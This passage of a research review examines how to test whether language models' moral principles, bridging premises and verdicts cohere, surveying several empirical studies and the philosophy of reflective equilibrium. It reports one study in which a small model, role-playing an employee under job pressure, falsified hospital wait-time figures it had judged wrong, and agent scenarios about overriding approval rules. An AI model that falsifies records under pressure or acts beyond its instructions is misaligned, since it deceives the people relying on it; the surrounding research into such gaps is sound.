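A model that calls tradition "not like me" and then recommends the traditional option has not contradicted itself. To do so, it would have to accept a principle such as "never put tradition before a child's security", agree that an option violates it, and still call that option right.

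In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked 23 general questions, including one closer to a principle: whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then described an autonomous car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits somebody else, and asked whether it should swerve. They worded each general question ten ways and measured how much the share of answers favouring a principle changed between the general question and the cases. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the four moral questions, it was 24 points for GPT-4.1 and 42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

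A model's answers about the car could contradict each other only if it calls sacrificing one life to save five unacceptable but says that the car should swerve. Even then, there is a contradiction only if it also agrees that swerving is such a sacrifice and that the car should never do anything unacceptable. A model that finds the sacrifice acceptable can say either that the car should swerve or that it should not, because "acceptable" doesn't mean "required". An answer to the general question implies nothing about another version, in which the car would hit two people instead of one.

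Some of the other pairs can't conflict. For example, Gu and colleagues ask the model whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing partners, then tell it that it is Peter and ask which of two women it likes. A belief about what people generally do doesn't commit Peter to liking either woman.

### The reply a user receives

People who ask a chat system for advice usually get a written reply rather than a multiple-choice answer. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) therefore compares models' stated values with the replies they write. Each of the 4,941 scenarios describes someone who wants guidance. For each of the same ten values, the model indicates whether advice to this person should encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral. Separately, the model writes the reply, either immediately or after four steps of written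 reasoning. Two other models, both versions of GPT-4.1, then label which values the reply encourages or discourages.

Rakshit and colleagues score the match with macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4o, the only model to answer every scenario, scored 0.45 when it replied immediately and 0.42 when it reasoned first. On a sample of 500 scenarios, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by about 0.04 but raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.02. Random labels scored about 0.30.

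These scores are low, but macro-F1 can be low even when most labels match, if one label dominates. Suppose a model says in 100 scenarios that advice should encourage benevolence, and its replies encourage it in 90 and leave it out in ten. Its stated values and replies match 90% of the time, yet macro-F1 is only 0.32 if the unused label "discourage" counts as zero, or 0.47 if that label is excluded. This could explain why Rakshit and colleagues found scores near the random baseline for benevolence and self-direction, which GPT-4o endorsed very often.

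The calculation also treats a value that the reply leaves out as neutral. If a model's stated values include encouraging benevolence, a reply that doesn't mention benevolence fails to follow through but doesn't contradict them. A reply that discourages benevolence would be a much clearer conflict. The paper's other measure limits how common such opposites could be. For GPT-4o's immediate replies, the average distance between stated and expressed values was 17% of the maximum. Opposite labels are the maximum distance apart, so at most 17% of the labels can be opposites, and only if all the others match exactly. The true share is probably far lower.

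Some apparent mismatches are also labelling errors. Agreement between the labelling models and human annotators was about 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Before counting a reply as a contradiction, a tester should show it to the model that wrote it, in a new session, and ask whether the reply discourages the value.

### Judging an act and choosing it

A model may also choose an act it has judged wrong. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this with 248 scenarios in which pressure makes a wrong act tempting. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus for an average below 30, and the director has said the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. She can enter the true figure, alter some of the hours to get 29, or ask for more time.

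The model gets the same facts and options in two separate sessions. In one, it reads about Dana and says which option she should choose. In the other, it reads "You are Dana" and chooses. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when told it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes instead in 20 of 32 runs.

OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed a screen. It did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure by replacing the sentences about the bonus and the jobs with mundane ones. Some of the mismatches may be due to format, since the model reasons in writing before it judges in one session but has to act by giving a single letter in the other. The formats differ in this way with and without the pressure, so this can't explain why pressure increases the mismatches.

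Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had this gap, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same original Llama weights, did not. The test found no gap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B either, though it could have missed small ones. All five models are small, so the results don't show how often larger ones act against their own judgement.

An action doesn't contradict a judgement the way a statement does. People often do things they believe are wrong, which philosophers call weakness of will, and their beliefs can still be consistent. The prompt "You are Dana" may also lead the model to predict what a worried employee would do. To find a contradiction, a tester should ask the model, while it is playing Dana, whether the option it chose is right. If it says yes in that role but no when asked about the same Dana in the third person, the two answers can't both be true. This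 test doesn't need a general principle, because both answers are verdicts on the same case.

Reblitz-Richardson also reports an earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude, in which nine models chose differently in the agent's role than in answer to the third-person question in 47.6% of 351 pairs. That experiment took one answer in each role and counted changes in either direction, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

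Reasoning before acting brought the actions of both OLMo-3 and Llama closer to their own judgements, whereas in Rakshit and colleagues' study it usually made written replies match stated values less well. Differences in format may explain this. In the hospital scenario, the models already reason in writing before giving a judgement, so reasoning before the action makes the two formats more alike. In Rakshit and colleagues' study, the model rates its values without the four reasoning steps, so adding them to the reply makes the formats less alike. A test of entailment should therefore let the model reason before every answer or before none.

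### Reasons and the choices they accompany

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked at reasons and choices within the same reply. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including that of Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. A language model assigned each justification to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of the replies in the top two stages, though only about 20% of people reason at those stages.

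The stage of the reasons was fairly strongly associated with the choice (Cramér's V of 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, particularly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of lower stages. They call this "moral decoupling" and describe it as logical incoherence.

That conclusion doesn't follow from Kohlberg's stages, because Kohlberg classified people by the reasons they gave, not by what they chose. Someone at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it alone. Heinz might refuse to steal because he is afraid of prison, or because he thinks nobody may take what another patient needs just as badly. So someone at a high stage can still make a conventional choice.

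The replies could still contain contradictions. If a model writes that life always takes priority over property but that Heinz should not steal, its principle conflicts with its verdict, provided it also agrees that the theft would save a life at the expense of property. A tester could find such cases by extracting the principle from each justification and asking the model, in a new session, whether the principle holds without exceptions.

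### Rewordings, rising stakes and cycles

Other studies test whether a model gives stable answers at all. In the rewording test by Bonagiri and colleagues, the best of 11 models scored 0.681 for consistency, where a higher score means the model gave more similar rules of thumb across paraphrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4, the more capable model.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine newer models in the role of agents that must either act or wait. In one of three scenarios, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of this scenario for each of five levels of harm, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and ran each of the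 25 versions 100 times. The other two concern selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering questions about a bank's use of personal data.

Changing only the wording changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points at the same level of harm. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. A company that tested an agent with one wording would have learned very little about how it would behave with another.

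Libert and colleagues chose scenarios in which both options are morally defensible. A model may therefore consider both intervening and waiting permissible, in which case it doesn't contradict itself by intervening under one wording and waiting under another. Someone who thinks both options are fine might even split 50–50, a result that Libert and colleagues count against a model. To check whether the 99-point shift reflects a contradiction, a tester could ask after each wording whether waiting is wrong. A model that answered yes under one wording and no under the other would contradict itself, because both wordings describe the same leak.

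The rising levels of harm allow the same kind of check as Maya's case of the cyclist with one broken arm or two. An agent might intervene to stop a small leak, wait during a larger one, and intervene again when the leak is larger still. These choices conflict with its principles only if it accepts that greater harm always strengthens the reason to intervene.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, came closest to testing whether a set of answers can all be true. They showed five models pairs of wrongful acts and asked which was worse. The acts violated seven kinds of principle, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, and comparing every kind with every other takes 21 pairs. Each model answered six sets of pairs at different levels of severity, each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of answers. The researchers read the probability the model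 gave to each answer as its first word, instead of repeating each question.

A model that calls cruelty worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty has answered in a cycle. If "worse than" is transitive, no ranking fits all three answers. In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), one ranking fitted the more probable answer to every pair, and the other 24 contained cycles. If a model chose at random between the two answers for each of the 21 pairs in a set, one ranking would fit all its answers in only about 0.24% of sets (7! ÷ 2²¹).

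Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model could be choosing among several rankings at random. Every ranking that puts cruelty above cheating and cheating above disloyalty also puts cruelty above disloyalty. So if such a model gives each of the first two comparisons a probability of 95%, it must give cruelty over disloyalty at least 90%. A model that gives it only 55% fails the test, even though its more probable answers contain no cycle. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed.

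If these probabilities measure a model's confidence, a failure is incoherent in the same way as being 90% sure of four statements that can't all be true. That assumption is very doubtful, because all five models answered without reasoning first and the order of the options had a large effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the cycles. Many of these changes may be small, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven counts as a change, but in one set Grok's ranking almost reversed. A tester should therefore ask about each pair in both orders, let the model reason first, and check directly whether it accepts that "worse than" is transitive.

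### Why unstable verdicts are hard to interpret

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single sensible ranking. But each model's average ranking matched none of the rankings in its individual sets, so the consistency came from the averaging and not from the separate answers.

Averaging can also produce contradictions. Suppose a tester asks about a purchase of meat in three wordings and gets these answers:

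| Wording | Is causing needless suffering always wrong? | Does this purchase cause it? | Verdict on the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | yes | yes | wrong |
| First person | yes | no | permissible |
| News report | no | yes | permissible |
| Majority | yes | yes | permissible |

The answers in each of the first three rows are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other, even though the model never accepted both premises while calling the purchase permissible. Taking the majority over repeated runs of *one* wording can cause the same problem if the model's answers to the premises vary from run to run. A tester can avoid it by counting a premise as accepted only if the model accepts it under every wording, though an unstable model will then have few applicable rules. A tester can also calculate the violation rate for each wording and report the whole range.

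An extreme shift like the one Libert and colleagues found makes a single violation rate almost meaningless. Suppose a model accepts a principle and a bridging premise under every wording, but its verdict follows from them under one wording and contradicts them under another. The violation rate is 0% or 100%, depending on which wording the tester used, and the average of 50% doesn't describe the model under either wording.

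Rewording a case can also change how the model interprets the facts. A leak may sound urgent in one version and routine in another, even if the numbers are the same. If the model judges that waiting endangers people in one version but not in the other, its different verdicts may both follow from one principle. To find out, the tester has to ask the bridging question, here whether waiting endangers people, in the same words as each version of the case.

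Reblitz-Richardson excludes scenarios in which the model's judgement is unstable, and reports how many there were. That is sensible for measuring a gap between judgement and action. But in the forum quarrels, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that instability was concentrated in the morally ambiguous cases, especially those in which the model blamed nobody. Excluding these would leave a test with mostly easy cases, where principles and verdicts are least likely to conflict. They also found that changing the instructions disrupted verdicts even more than rewording the quarrels did, and only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same in all three formats they compared.

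### How people do on similar tests

People aren't perfectly consistent, so perfect consistency would be a strange standard for a model. In Huang and colleagues' study, people answered five questions twice in the same session, with the options in a different order, and gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. If their principles and verdicts both changed that often, some apparent contradictions between them would just be changes of mind.

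The closest human counterpart to a test of principles against verdicts is a 2009 study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. She asked people about their general moral commitments and about trolley problems. Those who thought that consequences determine what is right were more willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, but the relation was far from perfect. Like most of the studies of models, this shows that general views and verdicts tend to go together, but not how many people held views that can't all be true.

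The principles people endorse may depend on which cases they have just considered. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that even among professional philosophers, the order in which they read a series of moral cases affected both their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. This complicates comparisons between people and models, because people who answer the cases first can choose a principle that fits their verdicts. They will then look more consistent than a model that answers each question in a separate session. A fair comparison needs the same order for both, and people should preferably have a long gap between the cases and the principles.

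### The missing experiment

The studies differ in what they ask the tested model and what they take for granted:

| Study | General statement | Link to the case | Verdict or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunes and colleagues | relevance of moral considerations | assumed | wrongness of an act |
| Huang and colleagues | how far a portrait is "like me" | labels on the options | recommended action |
| Gu and colleagues | yes or no to a general question | assumed | one of two options |
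| Rakshit and colleagues | values to encourage in this case | another model's labels | written reply |
| Reblitz-Richardson | not asked | not needed | judgement and action |
| Kasat and colleagues | reasons given with the choice | stage assigned by another model | action in a dilemma |
| Wasson and colleagues | transitivity assumed | not needed | which act is worse |

None of these studies collects a principle, a bridging premise and a verdict from the same model, and there seems to be no published study that does. Even Nokhiz and colleagues, who translated moral answers into logic, supplied some of the logical links themselves.

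*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) contains something very like a bridging question. Its examples start with a scenario and an action, describe the action's consequences, state a general precept, and end with a judgement that the action satisfies or contradicts the precept. In one example, Emma reports her employer for making a product that could harm consumers, and the judgement is that this satisfies a precept about public safety and accountability. In another, her decision delays a fix to the product, and the judgement is that it conflicts with public safety. To test entailment, a researcher would also need the model's answers on whether the precept holds without exception and whether Emma acted rightly.

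The missing experiment could use much of this material. The exam vignette, for example, needs only a few questions, each in a separate session:

1. Is it always wrong to gain an unfair advantage over others? If not, what are all the exceptions?
2. Does a student who copies a classmate's answers gain an unfair advantage over others?
3. Do any of the exceptions apply to this student?
4. Is it wrong for this student to copy the answers?

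If the model accepts the principle, says that copying gains an unfair advantage and finds no exception, it must call the copying wrong to be consistent. Collecting 320 such answers, with five wordings and ten runs of each wording, would take 16,000 questions per model. Libert and colleagues used 10,500 trials per model, so a test of this size is feasible.

The experiment would also need controls. Reblitz-Richardson instructed each model to choose the wrong action in some runs, to check that the method could detect a gap. A tester could similarly instruct a model to accept two premises and reject the conclusion, then count how many of these contradictions the method finds.

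A further control would show whether the model's stated principles have anything to do with its verdicts. The tester would keep the model's verdicts and bridging premises the same and calculate the violation rate twice, once with the model's own principles and once with those of a person or another model that disagrees with it. If 15% of the verdicts violate the model's own principles and 40% violate the other set, the model's own principles fit its verdicts better. If both rates are 15%, the cases may simply have been so easy that almost any principles would have fitted them.

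## Reflective equilibrium as a standard of coherence

A language model can have a violation rate of zero because its principles apply to almost nothing. Suppose its only stated principle is that torturing people for fun is always wrong, and it then gives verdicts on a hundred cases of lying, theft and organ donation. The verdicts neither contradict this principle nor follow from it, so the principle doesn't explain why the model condemns one lie and excuses another.

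*Reflective equilibrium* is a more demanding standard. People reach this state by adjusting their principles and verdicts to each other until the principles explain the verdicts. The term also refers to the method itself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the idea in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), in a discussion of logic. He argued that a rule of inference is justified if it agrees with the particular inferences people accept, and that those inferences are justified if they follow good rules. People amend a rule when it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular, but thought rules and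 inferences need no justification beyond their agreement with each other.

John Rawls brought the idea into ethics. In a 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he looked for principles that would account for the *considered judgements* of competent people. He gave reflective equilibrium its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Considered judgements are the judgements people make when they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Such judgements can concern a single case or be as general as a principle.

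Rawls also left out judgements that people make hesitantly, which risks discarding the ones that might correct the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who feels only a faint pull towards equality. A tester who keeps only a language model's most stable verdicts takes the same risk.

A *narrow* reflective equilibrium fits principles to a person's initial judgements and allows only minor corrections to them. Rawls preferred a *wide* one, in which people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may end up with very different judgements. Norman Daniels's *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979) describes wide equilibrium as a fit among considered judgements, principles and background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work.

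Daniels added that the background theories need some support of their own, a requirement called the *independence constraint*. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and defends this by arguing that nobody is responsible for their choices. If they accept the claim about responsibility only because of that conviction, it adds nothing to their case. The constraint is a serious problem for language models, whose principles and verdicts may both come from the same training.

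### Turning the method into a calculation

Critics have long complained that "fit" and "equilibrium" are metaphors. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) replaces them with quantities that a computer can calculate.

In their formal model, a person's *commitments* are the statements the person accepts, whether general or particular. They can't include both a statement and its exact negation, but they can contain less obvious contradictions. A *theory* is a consistent set of statements, called its principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them. The person can try out a theory without yet believing it. Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

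- *Account* is the match between the commitments and the theory's content. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply costs 1 point. Each implication on which the person has no view costs 0.3.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more.
- *Faithfulness* is the survival of the starting commitments. Each one that the person has since denied or dropped costs 1 point, and new commitments cost nothing.

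Let N be the number of statements under discussion, counting a statement and its negation as one. Then:

account = 1 − (points lost on account ÷ N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of statements in the theory's content)²

faithfulness = 1 − (points lost on faithfulness ÷ N)²

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

These weights come from the paper's examples, and others are possible. Because shortfalls are squared, a small one hardly matters and a large one matters a lot. Account also treats a verdict that contradicts the theory as no worse than one the theory leaves open, but every test of entailment depends on distinguishing the two.

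### Five verdicts about lying and litter

Beisbart and colleagues run the calculation on seven bare symbols. The following statements have the same logical links:

- L: every lie is wrong.
- H: an act is wrong if and only if it does more harm than good.
- Interview: lying in a certain job interview is wrong.
- Scarf: telling your sister that you love the scarf she knitted, when you hate it, is wrong.
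- Brakes: lying to a buyer about a car's brakes is wrong.
- Knife: lying to the man who is hunting for his wife with a knife is permissible.
- Glass: leaving broken glass on a beach is wrong.

In the case descriptions, the lie about the scarf and the lie to the man with the knife do more good than harm, while the broken glass and the lie about the brakes do more harm than good. The descriptions don't specify the balance for the interview. L implies the verdicts on the interview, the scarf and the brakes, but contradicts the verdict on the knife. H implies the verdicts on the brakes, the knife and the glass, but contradicts the verdict on the scarf.

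Suppose someone starts with the five verdicts and neither principle. The verdicts are consistent, so a minimal repair would leave them unchanged. They could also serve as their own theory, with each verdict as a separate principle. That theory implies every verdict but scores only 0.82 because it merely lists them.

The procedure finds the theory that scores highest with the current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes:

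| Step | Theory | Change in commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H and the interview verdict | none | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | the same | accept H, reject L, reverse the scarf verdict | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | H alone | none | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | H alone | drop the interview verdict | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

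The first theory contradicts only the scarf verdict, which the person then reverses. The interview verdict is a principle in the theory that implies only itself, so removing it improves systematicity more than it reduces account. The theory then no longer supports the person's commitment to that verdict, and the person gives it up. Another round changes nothing. The person now holds that an act is wrong exactly when it does more harm than good, accepts everything that follows from this in the seven-statement example, and has no view on the interview.

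At step 1, however, L combined with the glass verdict scores exactly as well as H combined with the interview verdict, and the program picks one at random. If it picks L, the person ends up believing that every lie is wrong, including the lie to the man with the knife, and has no view on broken glass. The final score is again 0.992.

A person can also give up a principle to keep their verdicts. In another of the paper's cases, the person starts with H and the verdicts on the interview, the scarf and the brakes. H contradicts the scarf verdict because it permits that lie. In the highest-scoring result, the person gives up H and adopts L, which explains all three verdicts.

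### When the best score is a contradiction

Beisbart and colleagues define a *full* equilibrium as a combination with the highest possible score in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. Their weaker definition also requires the highest possible score, but the theory only has to be consistent with the commitments. The highest score alone doesn't guarantee this consistency.

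If we swap two of the weights, so that faithfulness counts for 0.55 and systematicity for 0.10, and start from the same five verdicts, step 1 gives the same theory. At step 2, the person accepts H as before but keeps the scarf verdict, because reversing it would now lower the score through faithfulness more than it raised it through account. Nothing changes after that. The person began with consistent verdicts and now accepts both a principle and a verdict that contradicts it. This combination scores 0.991, and no other combination scores higher.

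A tester who adopts such a score should therefore check consistency separately. The example also suggests an answer to the common complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues point out that how conservative the method is depends on the weights, which the philosophical literature had mostly not discussed. A high weight on faithfulness preserves whatever someone already believed, while a high weight on systematicity discards reasonable verdicts for the sake of a tidy theory.

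### Whether the adjustments converge

The procedure always stops, because each change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. It can stop before reaching the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and some improvements require changing both at once.

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments. The procedure reached the highest possible score in 95% of them, and 75% of those results were full equilibria, or about 71% of all runs. In another 500 runs, they kept the starting commitments from their examples and varied the weights. Those figures were 88% and 65%, so about 57% of these runs ended in a full equilibrium.

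These are very small problems. Seven statements allow 2,187 sets of commitments, since the person can accept, deny or have no view on each. A test with 320 answers allows about 5 × 10¹⁵², so no program could compare them all. Beisbart and colleagues suggest letting each step change at most one commitment. This is closer to how people revise their views, but it might leave more runs stuck below the best score.

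Agreement between people is much harder to reach than equilibrium within one person. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities whose members were each guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The communities rarely settled on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how their members deliberated. Two language models could likewise give opposite advice even if each were perfectly coherent.

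### Thagard's looser kind of coherence

In *Coherence in Thought and Action* (2000), the philosopher Paul Thagard analyzes coherence using links between statements instead of a theory and its implications. A positive link joins two statements that support each other, a negative link joins two that conflict, and each link has a weight. Dividing the statements into accepted and rejected ones satisfies a positive link if both its statements are on the same side, and a negative link if they are on opposite sides. The most coherent division satisfies links with the greatest total weight. The program that sorted the claims of Athens and Melos uses a similar method.

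Entailment is one source of positive links, but so are explanation, analogy and usefulness for someone's goals, and any of them can outweigh it. Take the principle that needless suffering is wrong to cause, the premise that buying factory-farmed meat causes it, and the verdicts "wrong" and "permissible". Suppose that:

- the principle, the premise and "wrong" have positive links to each other, each with a weight of 1;
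- the two verdicts have a negative link with a weight of 4;
- because of the person's initial confidence, accepting the principle adds 2, accepting the premise adds 2 and accepting "permissible" adds 4.

Accepting the principle, the premise and "wrong" then satisfies a total weight of 11. Replacing "wrong" with "permissible" raises the total to 13, higher than for any other division, even though the principle and the premise together entail "wrong".

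Thagard's account may well describe how people make up their minds, but it is too lenient as a test of entailment, because a strong enough attachment to a verdict removes the contradiction from the result. Beisbart and colleagues instead criticize Thagard for not separating commitments from theories. Without that separation, nothing distinguishes a principle that explains many verdicts from an opinion that merely agrees with them.

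### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that confidence in a moral belief makes it more credible. If the starting judgements are prejudices, reflection may only make them more coherent.

Peter Singer gave the objection a scientific basis in 2005. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people consider the footbridge case. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors could kill at close quarters for a million years, while killing by switching a trolley became possible only very recently. He thinks this difference has no moral importance. A philosopher who devises a subtle principle to fit both verdicts may therefore be defending an evolved reaction that has nothing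 to do with right and wrong.

Defenders reply that this criticism applies mainly to narrow equilibrium. In a wide equilibrium, Singer's evolutionary explanation is a background theory, and anyone who accepts it can revise the footbridge verdict. Singer considers this reply close to empty, since a method that can accommodate every criticism doesn't seem to rule anything out. Thomas Scanlon answers that it rules out treating any class of judgements as beyond question from the start, or excluding any class before the reflection begins.

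Scanlon's answer is fair, but it means the method settles less than its defenders sometimes claim. Singer's opponents dispute whether the evolutionary story discredits the footbridge verdict. The method requires them to consider that question but doesn't help them much in answering it.

### Bad starting points and rival equilibria

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine someone who judges that killing people at random is morally required. If the person is calm, well informed and confident, and has nothing to gain, the judgement satisfies Rawls's conditions. The person could then adjust their other judgements and principles to fit it.

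The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies to the case of a person sincerely committed to random killing. One compares this person to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose unreasonable conclusions don't discredit scientific procedure. The comparison is imperfect, because an experiment can contradict the creationist, and it is much less clear what could contradict the person committed to killing. The other reply is that people who start from such different beliefs may not be unreasonable to reach different conclusions. This defends the method but implies that equilibrium can be worth very little. Scanlon accepts something close to this view, that a person can carry out the method conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles.

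The lying example shows that even one person can have several equilibria. Rawls expected this, and thought the course of the reflection might affect where it ends. Scanlon suggests going back to the point where two equilibria diverged and asking whether either choice was better. In the example, that point is the random choice at step 1. Most people would be far more certain about the man with the knife than about the scarf, and giving the knife verdict more weight would break the tie in favour of H. Beisbart and colleagues left such weights out to keep their model simple, though they say adding them would be straightforward.

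Professional philosophers' verdicts and principles also shift with the order in which they read cases. A tester who asks a language model to reconcile its answers should therefore raise the conflicts in several orders and compare the results. If the model always gives up whichever answer the tester mentioned last, it is probably deferring to the tester rather than weighing its reasons.

Particularists, who doubt that morality needs principles, can't reach the equilibrium that Rawls and Daniels describe. A definition in the index of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* might suit them better, since it only requires judgements at all levels of generality to fit each other. But this definition drops the requirement of explanation that distinguishes reflective equilibrium from consistency, so a tester should decide beforehand which version to use.

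### Constitutions that verdicts can't change

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) proposes using the method in training. In Constitutional AI, an existing technique, a language model criticises and revises its own replies in light of a written list of principles, and the developer uses the results for further training. Brophy thinks this resembles reflective equilibrium because it repeatedly adjusts judgements to principles.

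However, when a reply and a principle clash, only the reply changes. Brophy contrasts this with Rawls's treatment of majority rule. The principle that whatever the majority wants is just may seem plausible at first, but it conflicts with the considered judgement that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience, so the principle must be revised or rejected. Brophy wants developers to give their principles heavy weight but keep them open to revision in the same way.

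Developers do revise these documents. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, set out a new version for Anthropic's Claude models and list several Claude models among the contributors. For Brophy's proposal, the reason for a revision matters. If the authors changed a principle because it implied a verdict that they and the model found clearly wrong, the revision is a step towards reflective equilibrium. A change made to satisfy a new law or avoid bad publicity doesn't count, unless they also regard the law as evidence about what is right.

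It is also unclear whose equilibrium this would be. A developer who compares the principles with the model's replies and edits both may reach an equilibrium between the developer's own principles and judgements. The language model would then reflect that equilibrium without having weighed principles against judgements itself.

### Coherence as predictability

Researchers also train language models to be coherent without using correct answers from people. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this can work and explicitly connects it to reflective equilibrium.

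They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability a language model gives them. This joint probability is the probability of the first answer, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the list. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the more coherent pair, even though mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more common than mayonnaise, by 35% to 30%, when each question is considered separately.

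This definition does not require coherent statements to be logically consistent. Many people write that lying is always wrong and also defend lying to a would-be murderer. A model trained on their writing may give this pair of statements a high joint probability. A program that maximised coherence in this sense would then keep the contradiction and avoid only those that people seldom write.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, when some correct answers are available, this kind of coherence guarantees a minimum accuracy. The guarantee is strongest when the model's predictions are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They stress that the theorem covers the worst case and that they haven't compared the method with its rivals. In ethics, if the "correct answers" come from annotators, the theorem guarantees some agreement with the annotators but doesn't show that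 they are right.

In one experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required an answer key. On problems outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

When the model saw only its latest answers, it sometimes settled on a narrow set that was highly coherent and mostly wrong. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original context, before any revisions. This works much like faithfulness in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, since it stops the answers from drifting toward whatever set is easiest to make coherent.

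Coherence did help to expose false answers in mathematics. A very small language model assigned higher probability to GPT-5's deliberately misleading solutions than to its honest ones when each was scored alone. But honest solutions to related problems made each other more predictable than misleading ones did. Errors in algebra tend to conflict with other algebra, but the prejudices Brandt had in mind can support each other very well, so there is less reason to expect coherence to expose errors in ethics.

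### Moral labels without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied a related method to moral questions. They used four *base* models, which had learned to continue text but had no further training as assistants. The method, internal coherence maximisation, works as follows:

1. It gives a few statements random labels of "true" or "false".
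2. It proposes a label for another statement, or a new label for an old one.
3. It removes outright contradictions, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A".
4. It scores the labels by how well the base model can predict each one from all the others.
5. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

On 2,024 everyday claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the resulting labels matched people's labels at least 81% of the time for every model. On short scenarios about commonsense morality, agreement rose from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B and from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model. The gains were smaller on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, which the dataset classes as utilitarian. Both models reached only 60% on these questions, not far above guessing.

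Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. They show that a base model can recover common moral opinions from its own predictions, which is impressive but could happen without much reasoning. The scenarios have been public since 2020, so some may have been in the models' training data. The method also doesn't require the model to state a principle. Two labels may predict each other because the same principle explains both, or just because the same kind of person tends to hold both opinions.

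Another test mixes moral and factual questions. It combines rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, and counts a failure to affirm a right as social bias. The failure rate was 12.0% for base models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% with internal coherence maximisation. But one combination is people from North Korea and the right to leave one's own country. A model that denies that North Koreans *have* this right may be describing their government accurately. Failures were much less common when the statements said that people *should* have the right. Part of the improvement may therefore come from answering the factual statements as if they were moral ones.

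### What could count as a model's considered judgements

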